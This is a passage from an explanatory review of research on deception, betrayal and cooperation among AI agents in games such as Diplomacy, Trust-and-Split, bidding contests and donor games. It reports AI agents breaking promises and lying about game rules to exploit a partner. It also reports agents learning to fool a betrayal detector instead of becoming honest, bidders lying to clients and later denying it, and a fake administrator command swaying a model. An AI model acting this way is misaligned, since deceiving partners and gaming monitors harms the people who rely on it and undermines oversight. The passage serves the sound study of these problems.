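*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested Cicero in 24 new games. This time, the human players knew that at least one opponent was a bot. They marked their own lies and any messages they received that seemed to be lies. A program also compared the moves players promised with the orders they gave.

By the program's count, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans, while humans broke one in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. But only about half of the cases the program flagged were real broken commitments, and it couldn't detect an insincere offer of an alliance. The comparison supports Meta's side of the dispute but leaves out some of the broader promises that matter most.

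People had the opposite impression. They thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans. But they were bad at detecting lies, identifying only five of the 45 messages that other people admitted were lies. People also admitted to telling Cicero 273 lies. These made up about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to each other, so people were less honest with a player they thought was probably a machine.

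Cicero was fairly honest and still won 20 of the 24 games, but its honesty probably had little to do with winning. In a separate experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another and varied what some of them could say. Sending meaningful messages about moves instead of random ones gained Cicero only about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. DeepMind's agents benefited much more from negotiating, perhaps because their contracts were binding.

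### Scoring that rewards peace

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the players' goal. In the ordinary game, a player with five supply centres can maintain five units and has an incentive to do so. In the new version, players try to maximise points, and each centre that isn't supporting a unit earns its owner one point a year. A player with five centres and two units therefore earns three points a year. If neighbouring players also disarm, they can all keep earning points.

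This brings back the social dilemma, because any neighbour that keeps its army can take a disarmed power's centres and the points they carry. Agents based on language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, achieved high total scores when they played copies of themselves, and more communication went with higher scores. But agents that tried to exploit them could. The new scoring made peace worthwhile but did not enable peaceful agents to defend it, a problem that DeepMind's sanctions were designed to address.

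### Language models in the full game

Cicero needed special training for Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play the full game by giving them a text description of the board. In the main comparison, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model.

To measure betrayal, the researchers used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, as a judge. One copy picked out promises in the messages, and another checked whether the player's next orders kept them. They applied this method to four models, with eight games for each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises, 35%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 broke the most, 51%. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

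| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 19% broken | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| Not to interfere | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| To join an attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| To support a unit | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would restrict them most, and broke those. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, while supporting another unit requires a correct order. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders, and support orders were often invalid. Because the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, some of these apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. The judging was also imprecise. In a check on 50 messages, three versions of the judge agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting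 for chance.

Breaking promises did not clearly help the models win. In the main comparison, Kimi K2 scored 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5, on a scale that adds up years survived and supply centres held, with a bonus for winning early. The difference is well within the margin of error. Mistral-Small broke promises more often than Gemini and scored only 31.1. Competence mattered more. Rewriting Devstral-Small's instructions to discourage it from leaving units idle raised its wins from three games in ten to nine in ten.

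OpenAI's o3 scored highest overall and stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew, but those good relations may have held it back. With negotiation allowed, it led Kimi K2 by only 0.65 points. When the researchers turned negotiation off, its lead grew to 3.1 points. They suspect that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies, although Kimi K2 might also have benefited more from negotiating than o3 did.

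Duffy and colleagues tested lying more directly in a position where every other power considered Turkey an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method, such as reasoning, apologising or lying. Lies worked 11% of the time, and both lies and apologies did markedly better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. A command from a fake administrator worked 31% of the time. Mistral-Small played all the targets, so these figures may reflect the weaknesses of one small model.

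*Age of LLM* (2026) describes newer models also bluffing in a different game, a two-player war game in which neither side can see everything the other is doing. In matches that ended in military or nuclear defeat, about 28% of the losing models' final messages contained threats or boasts. For two models, MiMo 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share was close to half. Models also announced building a missile silo much less often than they announced other routine actions, although nobody had told them to hide it. These results show that the models can bluff and conceal without being told to. But with only two players and one winner, neither had much reason to help the other or earn its trust, so the results don't show how the models would treat a partner who relied on them.

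### Penalising betrayal in training

All these studies depend on recognising betrayal. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) looks for deceptive proposals in Diplomacy by comparing a player's suggestions with the moves Cicero's planner predicts. If someone proposes a joint attack but the planner predicts quite different moves, the offer may be a trap. A method like this could warn a player before a betrayal. A designer might also want to use a detector during training, to punish betrayal until agents stop.

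In *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal*, Pittaras (2022) tried this in a much simpler game. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each live in a row of five squares. Neither can see the food in its own row, so each relies on the other to say where it is. If Alice sends Bob to an empty square, his food goes uneaten and may appear in her row in the next round. But a hungry agent's messages become garbled, so Alice does worse if she starves Bob completely.

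Pittaras programmed Bob always to tell the truth and trained Alice by reinforcement learning. Alice learned to send false directions more and more often and earned more than the honest agent. Bob's only possible response was the garbled messages he sent when hungry, so the result is weak evidence about whether lying would help against an agent that could retaliate.

Pittaras then trained a small neural network to recognise betrayal from 33 measurements of the game, such as each agent's hunger, rewards and messages. It scored 68% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 49% for guessing. But when Pittaras penalised agents for the betrayal it predicted, they appeared to learn to bring the prediction close to zero without becoming honest. Pittaras suspects the 33 measurements did not fully capture deception.

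Suppose a lie earns 0.5 points, and the penalty equals the probability of betrayal that the detector reports. If that probability is 0.8, honesty is better. If Alice can lower it to 0.1 by changing which rounds she lies in, a lie earns her 0.4 points after the penalty. Training rewards her for finding such changes, just as selection rewarded Ofria's organisms for stalling in his test.

In this small world, Pittaras could have penalised every false message directly, because the program stores the food's location. DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents could similarly compare an exact contract with a move that everyone saw. A detector becomes necessary when promises are vague or breaches are hidden, which is also when an agent can most easily fool it.

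## Reinforcement learning that produces greed, and two ways to get cooperation

When Pittaras penalised betrayal, the agent appeared to learn to fool the detector. Two research groups have since looked for ways to train cooperative agents without a detector. The first changed the rule by which agents learn from their games, and the second changed the partners they play against. Naive multi-agent reinforcement learning trains each agent on its own reward and treats the others as a fixed part of the environment. Both groups had to overcome the mutual defection this tends to produce, even in repeated games where all the agents would earn more by cooperating.

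### A game about who values the coins more

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) introduced Trust-and-Split, a game in which two language models have to communicate to do well. In each round, the players, Alice and Bob, divide ten coins. Each is privately dealt rock, paper or scissors, and their hands are never the same. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. At first, neither knows who has the winning hand.

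Each player then sends the other one message, which can contain anything, including a lie. They take turns going first. Next, both players claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to ten or less, each player gets what it claimed. If they add up to more, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Both players then see the hands and the claims, so they discover any lie about a hand before the next round. A game lasts ten rounds, and each player has the better hand half the time on average.

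Suppose Alice has paper and Bob has rock, so the coins are worth more to Alice:

| What happens | Alice's points | Bob's points | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth, Alice claims 10 and Bob claims 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Both claim 10 and get five coins each | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Bob says he has scissors, Alice believes him and claims 0, and Bob claims 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In a single round, claiming all ten coins is the best move whatever the other player does, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma. But when Bob claims everything here, he gains 5 points and Alice loses 50. If the players always leave the coins to whoever has the better hand, they average 50 points per round instead of 27.5.

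Repetition should make cooperation easy to sustain. If Bob takes his 5 points and Alice claims everything from then on, he loses an average of 22.5 points in each later round, so cooperating is worthwhile for him if δ is at least 0.18. A successful lie gains him 10 points, which raises the threshold to 0.31, still well below the 0.5 needed in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Piche and colleagues also used two simpler games without messages. One was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They left out the game's name and called the moves A and B, so that the models couldn't simply recall advice about it from their training data. In the other, Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to each player, and both players know all the values.

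### Honest messages, greedy claims

The researchers first tried naive training with a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models. The model plays a group of games, and the algorithm makes moves more likely if they led to better results than the group's average. Each model played against copies of itself. The models were small, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

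Every model family became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated somewhat at first but gradually stopped. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models did better than pure greed for a while and then collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greed. In Split No-Comm, agents learned to claim as much as they could of every item, including those their partner valued more.

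This probably happens because few partners retaliate reliably early in training, so an agent that claims more coins earns more points and the algorithm reinforces the larger claim. Once both agents claim everything, either would lose points if it alone claimed less.

The agents in Trust-and-Split defected openly, like the fishing crew that announces it will take double its share. They told each other their hands truthfully, and then each claimed all the coins. This wasted nearly half of the available points, but someone who checked their messages against their hands would have found them honest.

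This combination makes sense given the incentives. A lie about a hand is useful only if it persuades the partner to claim less. When the partner claims ten coins whatever it hears, lying gains nothing, so training doesn't discourage an existing habit of telling the truth. If this explanation is right, agents should start lying once they have a partner that adjusts its claims to what it hears.

### A false claim about scissors

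Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a partner that did listen. The partner was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 17 times as large, which they set to low reasoning effort and did not train. The Qwen agent did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between their scores kept widening.

One of the Qwen agent's methods was to misstate which hand beats which. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B has rock, the Qwen agent has scissors, and both have said so. The Qwen agent would then say that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In its written reasoning, it worked through the arithmetic of the split without considering whether its partner might be deceiving it.

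The form of the lie may not be an accident. Each round ends with a reveal that exposes a false statement about a hand, but the agent had told the truth about its hand. Training only had to reinforce whatever messages led the partner to claim less; nobody taught the agent to look for a lie that the reveal would not expose.

The same kind of training therefore produced truthful agents when lying was useless and at least some lying when it worked. The agents trained against their own copies were truthful, but this is weak evidence that they valued honesty.

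The researchers found a similar pattern with GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, though they trained only one agent against it because of the expense. Exploitation began after about 150 steps. Neither target was among the strongest models of its time, both reasoned only briefly, and neither could learn from being cheated. The experiments show that a trained agent can find a weakness in a fixed partner given many attempts. They are much weaker evidence of how often two models meeting for the first time would deceive each other.

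### Giving weight to the partner's gains

One way to prevent greed is to train each agent on the sum of both players' rewards. Piche and colleagues did this too, and the resulting agents averaged 49.9 points with one another in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum of 50. But these agents had never needed to defend themselves, and when they played the greedy agents from naive training, they earned 17.5 points per round while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

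To avoid this, an agent has to withhold cooperation from partners that abuse it. Opponent shaping is a way to train such agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) traces it to work by Foerster and colleagues in 2018. The method trains an agent to account for how its actions change what the other agents learn, instead of treating them as a fixed part of the environment. Greed becomes less attractive if the partner would learn from it to be greedy later.

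Opponent shaping, a method for influencing what other agents learn, is as useful for exploitation as for cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that steered a learning partner towards mutually beneficial outcomes in some games. In others, including the standard iterated prisoner's dilemma, they steered it towards whatever gave the shaper the highest reward.

Early versions also required heavy computation. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a single extra term in the ordinary learning rule, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. The rule uses advantages. An agent's advantage in a given round is how much more it earned from that round onwards than it did in comparable games. Naive training makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage was positive. Advantage Alignment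 gives Alice's move in round t this credit instead:

credit = Aₜ + β × γ × Sₜ × Bₜ

Aₜ is Alice's advantage in round t and Bₜ is Bob's. Sₜ adds up Alice's advantages from all earlier rounds, with older rounds counting for less:

Sₜ = γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + γ³Aₜ₋₃ + …

γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. β sets the strength of the extra term, and when β is 0 the rule is the same as in naive training.

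The extra term is positive when Sₜ and Bₜ have the same sign, so its effect depends on how the game has gone for Alice:

| | Alice has done well so far | Alice has done badly so far |
|---|---|---|
| **The move helps Bob** | The extra term makes it more likely | The extra term makes it less likely |
| **The move hurts Bob** | The extra term makes it less likely | The extra term makes it more likely |

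This pushes Alice towards something like tit-for-tat. She learns to help a partner when things have gone well between them and to hurt it when they have not.

Suppose Alice has the worse hand and claims all ten coins, which gains her 5 points and costs Bob 50. Piche and colleagues divide points by 100, so ignoring later rounds, Aₜ is 0.05 and Bₜ is −0.5. For Trust-and-Split they set β to 2 and γ to 0.96. If Alice is 30 points ahead of comparable games so far, Sₜ is 0.3 and the extra term is 2 × 0.96 × 0.3 × (−0.5) ≈ −0.29. Her credit is then about −0.24, so training discourages the greedy claim. If she is 30 points behind, the extra term is about +0.29 and her credit is about 0.34, so training strongly encourages it.

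If β is too small, agents turn greedy as before, but if it is too large, they can exploit the formula. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so an agent can increase the extra term by doing badly when its partner also does badly. The researchers chose the smallest value of β that reliably moved the agents away from greed.

They also made two other changes to training. Agents sometimes played against older copies of their partner, so that they did not adapt only to its latest habits. And when the algorithm compared an agent's results with those of other games, it used only games with the same random deals, since an agent with lucky hands earns more whatever it does. Piche and colleagues removed each component in turn and ran each version three times:

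| Average points per round | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure greed | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without older copies | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the same-deal comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the extra term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the extra term made a large difference in all three games. Older copies mattered in Split No-Comm, and the same-deal comparison mattered in Trust-and-Split, where messages and hidden hands made results noisier.

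### How the trained agents treated others

To see how these agents, called AdAlign agents, behaved with different partners, Piche and colleagues trained eight of them for each game, starting from different random seeds. In Trust-and-Split, they paired them with the cooperators that had trained on summed rewards and the defectors that had come out of naive training:

| Player | Partner | Player's points | Partner's points |
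|---|---|---|---|
| AdAlign | AdAlign | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| AdAlign | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| AdAlign | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |

A defector earns 50.6 points per round against a cooperator but only 30.0 against an AdAlign agent, which is less than cooperators earn against the same agent. In one game, Bob made a greedy claim with the worse hand. Alice, an AdAlign agent, responded with a greedy claim in round 7 and went back to cooperating in round 9, after Bob had done so.

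Piche and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn to exploit this behaviour, as the Qwen agent had learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. They froze the AdAlign agents and trained new agents against them with the naive method. The new agents learned to cooperate, since no other way of playing earned them more. Selfish training can produce cooperation, then, if the partner already retaliates and forgives. This supports the idea that naive training fails because agents have no such partner to learn from at the start.

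Telling a model to play tit-for-tat was an alternative that required no training. This worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but produced less robust cooperation in both splitting games, even though the instructions defined cooperating and defecting for those games.

Two of the eight AdAlign agents in Trust-and-Split still became greedy. If those two earned 27.5 points when playing with agents of the same kind, the other six averaged about 46, so the overall mean of 41.6 understates how well the method did in the runs where it worked. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model used to generate text drifted away from those the training software calculated for the same text. The updates then became unreliable and the models often failed to follow the required format, though better engineering might fix this.

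The greedy runs may also explain some of the AdAlign agents' apparent exploitation of cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, the two greedy runs could account for the whole gap of 44.9 to 37.1 if they exploited cooperators as fully as the ordinary defectors did. In Split No-Comm, where two runs also turned greedy, the AdAlign agents beat unconditional cooperators by 134 to 102.7. Excluding the greedy runs on the same assumption leaves about 131 to 114. The successful agents there thus took somewhat more than their share from partners that never retaliated, but far less than a pure defector, which beats the same cooperators by 141.7 to 68.3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the AdAlign agents cooperated with unconditional cooperators.

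The method has only worked with one family of language models, Qwen 2.5. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3, another model with 7 billion parameters, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. They used the same settings as for Qwen, so adjusting them might have helped. All their games had two players, although the formula extends to larger groups by adding a term for each additional agent.

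Training also requires the other agents' advantages, which the developer can calculate only by knowing what rewards those agents received. This is easy in a simulated society, where one program records every agent's rewards. It would be much harder if the agents belonged to rival companies, or if some of the partners were people whose interests nobody had expressed as numbers. An AdAlign agent doesn't need this information after training.

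### Training against a mixed pool

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) got agents to cooperate while training each one to maximise only its own reward. They changed only whom each agent played. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was defined by five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A program drew all five at random, so the strategies ranged from almost always cooperating to almost always defecting, and many made little sense. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

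The game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, so each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The agents were small neural networks that took the game's past moves and rewards as input. They could not send messages, so the experiment tests cooperation and does not directly test lying.

VentureBeat wrongly described the result as a finding about LLM agents. The networks had a memory of 128 numbers and were never trained on text.

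Weis and colleagues trained them with two algorithms: a standard naive method, advantage actor-critic (A2C), and a new one, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent learns to predict how a game will continue, including its own moves and its partner's, starting from 200,000 example games between random fixed strategies. Before each move, it uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds for each option, then shifts towards the option with the better forecast. With either algorithm, agents in the mixed pool ended up cooperating with one another.

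### From best response to mutual extortion

The explanation builds on earlier research in which Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues trained "learning-aware" agents, which model how other agents learn. That research gave agents different roles. Some learned quickly, and others slowly learned to influence them. Weis and colleagues argue that in a mixed pool every agent plays both roles. Within a game, an agent adapts to its partner by reading the history of moves, without changing its network. Between games, training changes the network, which changes how the agent treats partners that adapt. Weis and colleagues tested the explanation by producing each stage separately.

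They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's type during a game and switch to the best response. If an opponent cooperates 90% of the time after the agent cooperates and 20% of the time after the agent defects, always cooperating earns 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 points per round, while always defecting earns 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the opponent's rates are 70% and 50% instead, cooperating earns 0.4 and defecting earns 1.

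With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the opponent's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. Few random strategies respond that strongly. If a strategy reacts only to the agent's last move, and its chances of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are both random, the difference is large enough one time in eight. An agent trained against such opponents mostly learns to defect, but it also learns to recognise the few that reward cooperation.

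In the second stage, Weis and colleagues froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, much as Extort-2 extorts a learning opponent. This worked because the frozen agent was good at finding its best reply, so the new agent only had to make cooperating on unfair terms the best reply. Under PPI, the new agent earned about 0.9 points per round, less than the 1 point for full mutual cooperation but more than the frozen agent earned. Under A2C, it earned about 1.25, apparently through more irregular exploitation.

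In the third stage, the researchers trained two extortioners against each other. Press and Dyson's fixed extortioners end in mutual defection when they meet, but these agents could adapt. Each pressured the other to cooperate and partly gave way during the game. Training then reinforced this cooperation, so both cooperated more from one game to the next.

In the mixed pool, the fixed strategies force agents to keep adapting, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners. Early in training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as the game went on.

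A2C reached cooperation less reliably in the third stage. Pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. A2C agents did converge to cooperation when they trained in the full mixed pool.

### Two changes that removed the cooperation

Weis and colleagues then altered the mixed pool in two ways, and both times the agents ended in mutual defection.

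One version of the experiment removed the fixed strategies, so agents trained only against another learner. For the PPI agents, it also replaced the example games with sequences of random moves. The agents no longer had a reason to learn to infer a partner's strategy, so an extortioner had little to exploit.

In the other version, the fixed strategies stayed, but the agents knew whom they were facing. At the start of a game, an agent received either the probabilities that defined its opponent's strategy or a signal that the opponent was another learner. It could then use a separate behaviour against learners, and that behaviour did not need to adapt during the game. Without this information, an agent has to treat a learner as a possible fixed strategy and see how it responds.

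Cooperation depended on the agents not knowing their partners' identities, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method. AI agents working for companies would often know which system they were dealing with, or could find out from its style. The experiment suggests that agents with this information in training might never learn to cooperate with one another. A developer could hide partners' identities during training, but would also have to keep agents from guessing them.

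Piche and colleagues' naive agents trained only against copies of themselves and became greedy, as did Weis and colleagues' agents when trained without fixed strategies. The language models also turned greedy in every run that used older copies but lacked the extra term, perhaps because older versions of one model are much more alike than strategies drawn at random.

Weis and colleagues are hopeful that their method will scale, because large models already adapt to what they read and have learned from very varied text. Meulemans, a co-author, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same dynamics with standard algorithms such as GRPO by using partners with different instructions or training. But the language models in Piche and colleagues' experiments had also learned from varied text and could adapt, and GRPO still made them greedy. If Weis and colleagues are right, the variety has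 to be present during reinforcement learning itself. Trust-and-Split would be a good place to test this, by replacing the fixed strategies with frozen language models given many different instructions.

### A disposition or a balance of threats

Two agents can cooperate because each is disposed to, and would do so even if its partner could not retaliate. They can also cooperate because of a balance of threats, in which each would punish the other for defecting.

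Cooperation by Weis and colleagues' agents depends on a balance of threats. The agents cooperate with other learners, which can put pressure on them, and defect heavily against fixed strategies that do not respond somewhat like tit-for-tat. The second group would include a partner that always cooperated, and the agents learned the best response to such a partner, which is to defect. This resembles the selective envy of the winning programs in the later prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Such an agent would treat people well only as long as they noticed how it behaved and could do something about it.

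The AdAlign agents are a less clear case. Duque and colleagues derive the extra term from self-interest, as a way for an agent to influence a partner that is learning. In practice, though, the term rewards the agent for helping its partner, whether or not the partner later repays it. The agent acquires a habit of reciprocity that remains after training, when the partner is no longer learning. Consistent with this, the successful AdAlign agents usually took only a little more than their share from unconditional cooperators, while a purely calculating agent would take everything.

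A habit of reciprocity is not enough to make an agent trustworthy. In all these games, each agent learns after every round what the other did, so no agent could betray its partner unnoticed during training. A researcher could add such chances to Trust-and-Split by telling one player that its hand in this round would never be revealed. That player could then gain up to 10 points by lying about its hand. If the AdAlign agents lied in those rounds but told the truth in the others, their honesty would depend on expecting their hands to be revealed.

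Threats are also a fragile basis for cooperation when agents make mistakes. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) examines agents that infer each other's intentions from moves that sometimes come out wrong. When such an agent plays against tit-for-tat, an accident disrupts cooperation only temporarily, because tit-for-tat forms no beliefs about its partner and so cannot come to see it as hostile. When two of these agents play each other, one may mistake an accident for hostility and retaliate. The other correctly infers that the retaliation was deliberate and retaliates too. Cooperation can then collapse permanently, and more accurate inference does not prevent this, because after the first mistake both agents read each other correctly.

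## Language-model societies in which lying is allowed

Several studies from 2026 put language models into societies where they could lie, without training them further. The agents change their behaviour only in response to the text they read, such as their instructions, a record of earlier rounds or their own notes. The studies differ mainly in whether an agent's past conduct carries over to its next encounter.

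### A client who cannot check

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bidding game that keeps no record of the agents' past behavior. In each of 50 scenarios from various industries, two language models compete for a client's contract. In one scenario, the client wants an online clothing shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior developer needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise what the client wants, so a bidder gains an advantage by lying about its schedule or price.

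GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. The game ends when it chooses a bidder, so it never finds out if the winner can't deliver. Another copy of GPT-4o is given the bidders' true details and counts their false claims. Its judgments about which turns contained a false claim closely matched those of human experts.

The researchers tested six models under two sets of instructions. One set allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves, and the other did not mention deception. One of the two bidders then revised its strategy once. It played a session of five rounds, reflected on why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows results before and after this revision:

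| | Wins, deception not mentioned | Turns with a false claim | Wins, deception allowed | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Max-Preview** | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% | 12% → 56% | 70% → 82% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp** | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% | 4% → 24% | 66% → 74% |
| **Kimi K2** | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% | 0% → 30% | 64% → 70% |
| **GPT-5** | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% | 8% → 46% | 78% → 86% |
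| **Grok 4** | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% | 10% → 42% | 50% → 64% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% | 6% → 46% | 72% → 82% |

The models were already lying before they revised anything, so they did not learn to lie through competition. Even when nobody had mentioned deception, they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. After revision, this rose only to between 90% and 98%, but the models mostly lied in more of their turns.

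### Near-zero scores and unnamed opponents

The rise in win rates is harder to interpret. Only one bidder revised its instructions, and Ying and colleagues do not say which model it competed against afterwards. In the earlier contests, the same six models filled both roles.

The low "before" figures are also strange. They come from contests in which each bidder made a single pitch. The client was instructed to name one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%. With deception allowed, the first bidders won 7% of these contests on average and the second bidders 3%, so the client apparently chose nobody in about nine out of ten.

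Ying and colleagues also ran debates, in which the bidders replied to each other over several turns and the win rates do add up to 100%. When the instructions did not mention deception, first bidders that had not revised anything won 36% of debates on average, while the revised agents in the table averaged 37%. With deception allowed, the unrevised first bidders averaged 29% and the revised agents 41%. The comparison is rough because the pairings differed, but much of the apparent gain may come from the client choosing a winner more often. If the client always chose a winner after the revision, only Qwen, with deception allowed, won more than half its contests.

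### Honesty in name

In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios, three of the models received guidance on how to revise their strategies. One version encouraged deceptive tactics and ranked ethics below victory. The other instructed the agents to win by being the best option and not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation, although the game had no way to catch lies and the agents had no reputation in it.

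Both kinds of guidance produced strong bidders. Kimi won 90% of its contests after the deceptive guidance, and Gemini won all of its contests after the honest guidance. Ying and colleagues conclude that agents can win honestly only with more intense rhetoric. They base this on a measure that was about 3.7 for agents without guidance but 5.3 to 5.4 for Gemini and Kimi after the honest guidance. But they define this measure as the number of false claims per session. The agents given the honest guidance lied in fewer turns but told more lies in total, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an honest bidder would do.

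The researchers then took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tested them in nine others. Agents without a revised strategy won 11% to 22% of these contests. Gemini and Qwen won all of them with deceptive strategies, and Qwen won 67% with honest ones. Ying and colleagues infer that deception transfers more easily than honesty. This is plausible in their game, because a deceptive bidder can promise to meet any client's budget and deadline, whereas a truthful pitch depends on what the bidder can do. But all nine scenarios had the same kind of client, who could never check a claim, so the result doesn't show that deception would work on anyone more careful.

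The agents' notes suggest that much of the lying was deliberate. Without guidance, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When asked afterwards, these agents recognised every deceptive statement the auditor had found. After the deceptive guidance, Gemini and Qwen failed to acknowledge about 30% of such statements. Some agents that admitted to deception excused it, for example by calling it bluffing.

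### What would make deception evolutionarily stable

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few individuals using any other strategy do worse and die out. A researcher could test the claim by filling a population with liars, adding a few honest bidders, and letting the more successful bidders multiply for many generations.

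The bidding game had no such population. One agent revised its instructions once, and no strategy spread or died out according to its success. Ying and colleagues allowed only one revision so that they could separate its immediate effect from long-term drift. This is a reasonable way to study a first step, but it can't show whether a strategy is stable over time. Defection spread at first in Axelrod's evolving populations, and he might have concluded that it was the winning strategy if he had stopped them then.

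Deception could still be stable in this game because the clients never learn. A junior developer who admits to needing 21 days will keep losing to one who promises 14. That would change if disappointed clients could warn others. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their game may not capture how reputation works over time.

### How strangers can rely on a record

The simplest model of reputation is the donor game. Agents meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give up c points so that the other receives b points, where b is larger than c. The same two agents never meet again, so tit-for-tat can't work, because the recipient has no chance to return the favour or punish a refusal. But if other agents hear what the donor did, they can treat it accordingly.

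Suppose an agent loses 1 point by helping and the recipient gains 3. In every round, each agent has one chance to help a stranger and one chance to receive help from another. If everyone helps, each agent earns 3 − 1 = 2 points per round.

Now suppose one agent never helps, and the others refuse to help anyone they know has behaved this way. With probability q, the stranger who could help this agent knows its record and refuses. Otherwise, the agent receives 3 points and gives nothing in return. It therefore averages 3 × (1 − q) points. If q is 0.2, it earns 2.4 points and does better than the helpers. If q is 0.5, it earns only 1.5. Helping is worthwhile when q is above 1/3, or in general when:

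qb > c

Nowak and Sigmund derived this condition in 1998. It has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with q, the chance of knowing a stranger's record, in place of relatedness. In the bidding game, q is zero.

The record also has to show whom an agent refused to help. Suppose Alice refuses to help Bob because he is a known cheat. If Carol learns only that Alice refused someone, she will refuse to help Alice, and others may then refuse to help Carol. In this way, punishing cheats will ruin the reputations of honest agents. Even a perfect record will omit conduct that no one observed.

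In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a donor game over several generations. Donors received information about how the recipient had treated others. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and new agents drew on the survivors' strategies when writing their own. Groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, followed by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and then OpenAI's GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs with the same model. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

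Cooperation among changing partners still seems fragile. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues in which the cooperation that came from repeated play deteriorated when agents' partners varied.

### Permission to lie and a memory of past lies

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of a record. In its game, 20 copies of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, each control polluting industry, green industry and military forces. An agent can attack one neighbour per turn, and takes some of that neighbour's industry if its own army is larger. An agent with no industry left is eliminated. Pollution and large armies use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out within 40 turns. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the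 biosphere.

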